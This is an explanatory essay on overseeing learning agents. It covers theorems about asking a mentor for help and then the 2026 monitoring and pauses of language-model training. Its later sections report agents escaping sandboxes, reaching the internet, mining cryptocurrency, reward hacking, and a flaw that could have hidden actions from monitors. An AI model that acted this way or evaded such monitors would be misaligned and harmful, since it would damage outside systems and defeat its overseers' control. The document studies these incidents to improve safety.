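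Breaks and rotation do not make dangers any less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, between longer periods without feedback. It also led to more false alarms, as one would expect if it works by making people less reluctant to report a target.

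In robot training, the equivalent would be to insert test events, such as a recorded near-fall or a command to drive over the edge that the program never sends to the wheels, and check whether the overseer reacts. If ten of every 1,000 alarms are real, 100 inserted tests would raise the share that deserve a reaction from 1% to 10%. The tests would also lead to more false positives, and a method such as RLIF would then punish the agent for harmless actions.

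The evidence for inserting tests is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no better for detecting cancers than having two people read each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* revisited the idea after noting that the effect had been hard to reduce by other means. Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if the recordings repeat.

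Inserted tests provide an estimate of $h$ even if they don't improve attention. Without them, the estimate has to come from real emergencies. An overseer who reacts correctly to 90 of 100 realistic tests has a true rate of roughly 82% to 95%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the tests throughout a shift would also show when the overseer needs to be relieved.

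## What can be proved about asking for help

An overseer who misses some dangers may still be necessary, because in some environments no agent can learn safely without help. The proof uses a robot that must press one of two buttons at every step. In world A, the left button gives 1 point per press, and the right button locks the robot forever in a room where it gets no points. In world B, the buttons are swapped. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this form, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The proof rests on four premises.

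1. Both worlds are possible, and the robot has to do well in whichever one it is in.
2. Nothing that the robot can observe before its first press differs between the two worlds.
3. The robot can never leave the locked room.
4. Nobody helps it.

Suppose the robot's first press is on the left button with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss is $(1-p)T$ points in world A and $pT$ points in world B, compared with always pressing the correct button for that world. The two losses add to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more, whatever $p$ is. Refusing to press would not help, since the robot would earn nothing in either world.

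The earlier argument about first errors applied only to model-free agents without prior knowledge. The two-button example applies to every kind of agent, because even a perfect learner cannot tell apart two worlds that have so far produced the same data.

Prior knowledge removes one of the first two premises. A reliable label on the buttons would let the robot see which world it is in, and a designer who knows that the left button is safe can rule out world B. Wendl and colleagues' 2026 guarantee also relies on prior knowledge, since it starts from a policy that someone already knows to be safe. Believing that world A is more likely is not enough. If world A has a probability of 99%, a robot that presses left loses $T/100$ points on average, and it still loses everything if it is in world B.

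Reversibility removes the third premise. If the robot can walk out of the room in 20 steps, it can try the left button and lose about 20 points at worst, which is negligible over a million steps. Regular resets have the same effect, but Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees under resets eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A person can provide the reset. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) consider a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. Because help comes only after the mistake, this works for a dropped object but not for a damaging fall down the stairs.

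The fourth premise no longer holds if the robot gets help before its first press. Someone who knows the buttons only has to press the correct one once while the robot watches.

### Regret and the share of steps spent asking

In the theorems that follow, the overseer is a *mentor* or *advisor*, who chooses or demonstrates an action when the agent asks. *Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than a reference policy. With the mentor as the reference, it is

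$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would have reached by step $t$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's own state and action. The mentor's states have to appear separately. Some definitions compare the two policies only in the states that the agent reaches, and by that standard a robot in the locked room does perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

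Let $Q(T)$ be the expected number of times the agent asks for help. A useful agent needs both its average regret $\text{Reg}(T)/T$ and its query rate $Q(T)/T$ to go to zero as $T$ grows. An agent can trivially achieve the first alone by always asking, which leaves no regret, or the second alone by never asking.

The share of steps on which the agent asks for help can go to zero while the total number of queries keeps growing. If the agent asks $T^{3/4}$ times in $T$ steps, it asks 1,000 times in 10,000 steps and about 31,600 times in a million, so the share falls from 10% to 3.2%. Low average regret also allows some catastrophes. A robot that falls down the stairs 100 steps before the end of a million-step run loses at most 100 points if each step is worth at most one point. Regret of this kind therefore limits early falls much more than late ones, and it includes injuries to people only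 if the reward does.

### An agent that delegates

Kosoy's agent has one extra action, which is to delegate to an advisor who then acts in its place. The agent observes what the advisor did and what happened. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior, and one of them is true.

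The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that in every state they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and they take an optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. This requires little skill. If all four available actions are safe, an advisor who chooses at random meets the standard for any $\epsilon$ below 0.25. The agent therefore can't just delegate forever and has to become better than its advisor.

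The agent deletes hypotheses that have become very improbable. From time to time, it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

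The check keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, because any action that passes is one the real advisor might take, and the real advisor never enters a trap. The number of delegations stays limited because the agent delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about the advisor, and the advisor's next action is then evidence about which hypothesis is right.

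The theorem uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes the effective horizon about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, as a share of the maximum possible reward, and satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\gamma) < C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Xi$ depends on $N$, $\epsilon$, the number of actions and the cost of recoverable mistakes. The number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With a horizon 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret is ten times smaller. The agent delegates about ten times as often in total, which is a thousand times less often per step.

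The bound weakens quickly as the list of hypotheses grows, because $\Xi$ grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and 1,000 for a hundred. Ignoring the other factors, the bound falls below 100% only for horizons longer than a million steps with ten hypotheses, or a trillion with a hundred. A trillion steps take more than 6,000 years at five actions per second, and a hundred hypotheses would still be far too few to describe an office building seen through a camera.

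### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an infinite set of world-models instead of a short list. These models may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the set must include the true world. For a rich set, the calculations are far beyond any computer.

The agent ranks the world-models by how probable they are given its experience, and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

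$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ is the set of models kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It asks if the mentor's value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

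Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and its probability of asking goes to zero. They give no number of steps by which either happens. Their safety theorem, by contrast, covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let $E$ be an event that has not happened yet, such as a fall down the stairs. Then

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big) \ge 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

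where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. The event must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to compute, but the designer does not have to describe it or even think of it.

The proof uses the trap argument in the agent's favour by considering a world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two worlds produce the same observations, so the agent can never rule out $\mu_E$, and the probability of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of the true world. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, and any policy that causes $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

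$\beta$ may need to be very close to 1. Suppose the true world starts with a probability of one in a million and $c_E$ is 0.01. A 99% guarantee then requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-10}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over. If it rose to 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be as large as 0.00005.

The theorem also applies to good events. The first delivery to the second floor is as unprecedented as the first fall, so a very pessimistic robot will probably wait for the mentor to go there first. This is the same conflict between novelty alarms and exploration, except that here the mentor does the exploring.

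The agent can still do better than the mentor it has observed. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Cohen and Hutter also require the mentor only to behave safely, not to recognise danger. They note that an overseer who intervenes may fail to see that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that overseer would never carry it out.

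### Asking when no similar answer is on record

Neither of these agents has a practical way of telling whether a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace reasoning about possible worlds with a measure of distance. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The agent never observes this probability. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps and its own:

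$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

This total has to go to zero, which is a much stricter requirement than the average going to zero. If an agent has a $1/T$ chance of catastrophe at each of $T$ steps, its average risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, but its chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 63%.

The main assumption, called *local generalization*, is that an answer given in one state $s'$ is nearly as good in a similar state $s$:

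$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof uses the numbers from 0 to 1 as states and divides them into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

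With 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. It spends about 900,000 steps in those sections and guesses wrong on half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or one in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe throughout.

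Plaut and co-authors escape this result by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class of limited complexity, which excludes policies that switch arbitrarily between thousands of sections. In the version from 2025, the agent works as follows:

1. A learning program proposes the action that it expects the mentor to choose.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on record in which the mentor chose that same action.
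3. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks, copies the answer and records it.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help on a small, random share of steps, which gives the learning program more corrections. The learning program limits the number of wrong proposals, and the distance test limits the harm from each one to $L\varepsilon$. The safety proof multiplies these two limits to bound the total harm. A separate counting argument shows that the distance test does not cause too many queries.

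The second step compares actions as well as states, so the robot would also ask for help at the familiar staircase. If the mentor last chose "forward" at 1.2 metres from the edge and $\varepsilon$ is half a metre, the robot will ask before it drives forward from any point within 0.7 metres of the edge.

Avoiding catastrophe does not ensure that the robot delivers anything, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 with what they believe is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. In one version of the theorem,

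$$\text{Reg}(T)\in O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big),\qquad Q(T)\in O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb E[D^n]\big)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the dimension of the state, $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two visited states. The number $\sigma$ is smaller when the environment can concentrate on particular states.

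The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If every action has almost the same consequences as the mentor's, the agent's run seldom diverges from the mentor's. If the total probability of diverging is $\delta$, the agent loses at most about $\delta T$ points from it, and because $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows, this loss grows more slowly than $T$.

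How much more slowly depends on $n$. The table leaves out every factor except the power of $T$.

| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps spent asking in a run of one million | Length of run for which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 100 million steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion steps |
| 4 | 25% | $10^{20}$ steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |

Four dimensions can describe the delivery robot's position on one floor, its direction and its speed, but not a camera picture. The query counts are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that using existing data could considerably reduce the number of queries.

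### Where the anomaly score comes in

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 assume a perfect measure of distance, but practical systems use an anomaly score instead. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues suggests this substitution, and the 2025 paper describes a perfect detector of unfamiliar states as a major open problem.

If a detector misses a fixed share of unfamiliar states, longer runs become more dangerous instead of safer. For a one-dimensional state with $L = 1$, again keeping only the powers of $T$, the learning program makes about 32 wrong proposals in a million steps. Since $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the expected number of catastrophes with a perfect detector is at most about 0.03. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one in 1% of those 32 cases, and each mistake can cause a catastrophe, the limit rises by 0.32. In a run of 100 million steps, there are 100 wrong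 proposals. The limit with a perfect detector falls to 0.01, but the same miss rate now adds 1 to it.

The thresholds are also set differently. In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ gets smaller as the run gets longer, whereas a conformal threshold fixes the miss rate per dangerous episode, regardless of how many there will be.

Local generalization can fail even with a perfect detector. At 1.5 metres per second the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, so "forward" may be safe 0.8 metres from the stairs and fatal at 0.7. $L$ must then be at least 10 per metre, and if safe changes to fatal at a single distance, no finite $L$ is large enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would place these positions far apart. That seems right, but building that description requires knowing where the danger begins.

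The other two agents also have rough counterparts in practice. An ensemble of learned models resembles a small version of Cohen and Hutter's set. However, Xu and colleagues' look-ahead system averaged its models' warnings, while a pessimist would act on the worst one. If all the models share a blind spot, the world in which the robot falls is missing from the set, and the proof no longer applies.

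### What the theorems assume of the mentor

All these results assume the agent can ask at any step and receive the answer before the environment changes. Like the intervention rate, they don't include the time the mentor spends waiting for questions; they count only the questions themselves. If nobody answers, the agent needs a safe way to wait, which none of the theorems provides.

A small error rate in the answers is harder to allow for. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is fatal, a rate far lower than those measured in people who watch for rare dangers. Over 31,600 questions, about three fatal answers are expected. In both Kosoy's bound and that of Plaut and colleagues, the number of questions grows with the length of the run, so no fixed error rate above zero is low enough for every run. Errors also affect what each agent does without help.

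Kosoy's delegation theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. An advisor who chooses "forward" at the stairs even once in 10,000 times violates that assumption. The agent also checks only whether the advisor would *ever* take an action, so it treats this rare slip as permission. If the agent then follows a hypothesis in which the stairs are a short cut, it will choose "forward" deliberately. Requiring a minimum probability for the advisor's action would exclude rare slips, but the published theorem does not cover that version.

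**Pessimism.** Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem still holds, because it does not cover the mentor's actions. The agent will probably still not cause the first fall. But once the mentor has caused one, a fall is no longer unprecedented. A *second* fall would be unprecedented, but its description is more complex, so the same $\beta$ may not be high enough to prevent it.

Plaut and co-authors compare the agent with the mentor, so their guarantee is only as good as the mentor's performance. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk at each step has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely, and the agent is then guaranteed little more than that. If the risk is one in 100 million, the mentor's chance rises to 99%.

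Random mistakes in the answers are worse for this method than a consistently imperfect policy, because the theorem assumes that all the answers fit one policy in the known class. Without that assumption, according to the 2025 paper, the usual learning bounds are too weak to show that average regret goes to zero. The agent would also record the mistaken action and treat it as safe in every state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the one where the mistake was made.

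Asking two mentors and acting only when they agree would reduce random errors. If their errors were independent, both would give a fatal answer at most once in 100 million questions. But two people looking at the same misleading camera image are likely to make the same mistake.

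## Supervising language-model agents during training

In these theorems, the agent waits for the mentor's answer before it acts. People can rarely answer in time when the agent is a large language model, a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. Developers connect the model to *tools*, programs it operates by writing commands, so that it can run code, edit files or search the web. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grading program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, tools and grader together form a *reinforcement learning environment*. Each attempt normally takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's commands from affecting anything else.

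If 5,000 attempts run at once and each agent issues a command every ten seconds, the agents issue 500 commands a second. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that the overseer needed in Pong, 400 people would have to read commands at the same time, and judging a page of code takes far longer than judging the height of a paddle. Automatic monitors therefore check the commands, and people respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

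### From wheels to commands

Most of the earlier notions have a counterpart here:

| | Delivery robot | Language-model agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A command to the wheels | A command to a tool, or a message |
| Example of a catastrophe | A fall down the stairs | Damage to a computer system outside the sandbox |
| What a program can block | A movement | A command before the tool runs it, or a network connection |
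| What the score is based on | Position, speed and camera picture | The model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its commands |
| Who answers the alarm | The overseer | Safety, security and research staff on call |
| What a pause stops | The robot | One attempt, one environment or the whole training run |

A program can block a network connection without judging whether the command behind it is dangerous. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes sandboxes in which each task has a list of permitted destinations, and a filter rejects all other traffic. Limits on which files the agent can read or change hold even when it has administrator rights inside the sandbox. The DeepSeek researchers concede that these controls offer no general defence against destructive behaviour, such as an attack on the operating system's core, and that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour.

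Computing the score is harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's commands, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Because the investigators look for specified dangers, they are more like Blockers than anomaly scores, which need no such list. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by whatever it monitors.

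Using several stages helps with the false alarms that swamp any detector of rare events. Let $r_i$ be the share of real dangers reaching stage $i$ that it passes on, and $f_i$ the same share for harmless cases. With three stages, the shares that reach a person are

$$R = r_1 r_2 r_3, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 f_3$$

If every $r_i$ is 0.99 and every $f_i$ is 0.01, a person sees 97% of the dangers and one harmless case in a million. The real $F$ would probably be higher, because the harmless cases that the first stage wrongly flags are the hardest for later stages to clear. No later stage can recover a danger that the first one misses, so the first should err towards false positives.

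### Judging a sequence of commands

A monitor that scores commands one by one can miss a danger that lies in their combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had already deployed it internally for limited use, so the example comes from deployment rather than training. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it worked towards other systems' private solutions through steps that could each look acceptable.

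OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. This is encouraging, but the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI had built the safeguards after studying such failures.

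That system stops the agent before consulting a person, whereas OpenAI's August procedure for training consults a person first. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something suspicious. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the staff on call, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Treating an unresolved alarm as real is the right default. But if both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent can continue for an hour and run 360 commands at one every ten seconds.

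Fortune (2026) described the final step as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own text leaves the pause to staff. However, guidelines that OpenAI published in late September call for a live monitor that misses very little, an alert to a person on call, and an automatic pause of the affected run before it causes harm, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

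### An alarm from the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained a language model called ROME. The first sign of trouble during training came from the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service, which nobody had set up to supervise the agent. Early one morning, it reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some involved attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

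The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had issued the commands. It had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors for mining. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

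The training curves showed no early sign of the behaviour, which is unsurprising because an agent's reward need not change when it does something harmful alongside its task. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Its logs are good evidence that the agent issued the commands but weaker evidence of why, because the model may also have learned such habits from earlier training text.

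The case also shows how an alarm can lead people to the wrong explanation. After a firewall flags a connection, somebody still has to trace it to a training episode, which requires intact records. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

### The pauses of 2026

The incidents that led to the first pauses of 2026 happened during evaluation, when developers test what a model can do. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from another organisation's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. It also discusses a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

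Both companies nevertheless paused parts of their training, and Fortune reports that both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, followed an incident during training.

| Company | What it paused | Occasion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs of critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra | The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
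| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | The evaluation incidents | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still awaited manual review or a better classifier |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September | A breach during training | Both resumed on 1 October |

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which a model had used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then extended the pause to its other most capable models.

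The press gave two different reasons for the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to the configuration error. The second account fits the dates better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, before the disclosure.

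During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that allowed them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and cut off internet access before restarting training.

A developer can also undo part of the training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of work on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic restored a copy saved before the model learned this behavior and changed the environments. Restoring a copy does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a message or damaging a system.

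### Stopping an agent without teaching it to hide

Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks a suspicious command before the tool runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. If it did the same in training, an agent whose task ended early would usually miss the reward, so training would favour any forbidden behaviour that the classifier failed to detect, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner. Anthropic therefore used a modified classifier in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

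Anthropic does not describe the modification. One option would be to leave stopped attempts out of the training data so that the agent gains nothing from evading detection. But the agent would then learn nothing about the forbidden command, much as the delivery robot learns nothing about "forward" when the program deletes the step.

The model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, presents the same difficulty. It helps a monitor only as long as the model writes down what it is really doing. If a grader rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that reveals misbehaviour. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, automatic graders would therefore not see the reasoning. Anthropic also tries to keep it out of training, but found that configuration errors had caused some training runs to include it.

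### Can people arrive in time?

The case for automatic monitors with human escalation rests largely on scale, since nobody has proposed a way for people to read every command. How well it works depends on timing. If the monitors need $t_{\text{detect}}$ to raise an alarm, and people need $t_{\text{respond}}$ to stop the agent, they can prevent a harm that takes place $t_{\text{harm}}$ after the first visible breach only if

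$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

OpenAI tested this by replaying the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. According to Business Today, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even an hour's deliberation would have left ample time to intervene before the break-in. The result is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI knew about this one when it expanded the system. A replay also cannot show how agents would have reacted to the monitors.

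People who put containment first can point out that the alarm came after the escape. In September, 18 minutes passed before anyone looked at the alert, and the model had already reached the internet. Some harmful actions take only a second, and Condon describes agents that found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. If the information had been confidential, pausing the agents later could not have made it secret again. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review of the agents' past actions.

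This objection seems decisive for fast, irreversible harms. If the overseers count any contact with the live internet as a catastrophe, an alarm about that contact comes too late, and only a barrier or an automatic block can prevent it. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, presents offline environments as part of its new approach.

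Containment can also fail, as the September breach and OpenAI's attacks on its own sandboxes showed, and monitors are how people find out when it does. Even Alibaba's firewall helped mainly by raising an alarm that people could investigate. Strong barriers also give those people more time, since an agent takes longer to do harm if it has to get through three barriers instead of one.

Combining a sandbox with a monitor provides less protection if one flaw can defeat both. Suppose that one in 10,000 escape attempts succeeds and that the monitor misses 1% of escapes. If the two fail independently, a million attempts lead to 100 escapes, one of which goes unnoticed. If the flaw that lets agents out of the sandbox also disables the monitor, all 100 go unnoticed.

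METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness of this sort in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reported in October that agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. After the attacks it staged during the September pause, OpenAI reported no easy way for agents to get online unseen by its monitors, according to a statement quoted by The Tribune, but more difficult ways may exist.

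### Approval before the run

People can still make decisions in advance if they approve whole environments or training runs instead of single commands. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries.

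Anthropic tried requiring approval for environments in April, when it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, and reinstated those only after they were repaired.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking, to find out what such flaws can do. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, but it does not measure how much a few of them contribute, because it used a far higher concentration of them than normal training would.

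Reviewing environments also takes far fewer human decisions than reviewing commands, and people have time to make them. Anthropic's reviewers still wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.
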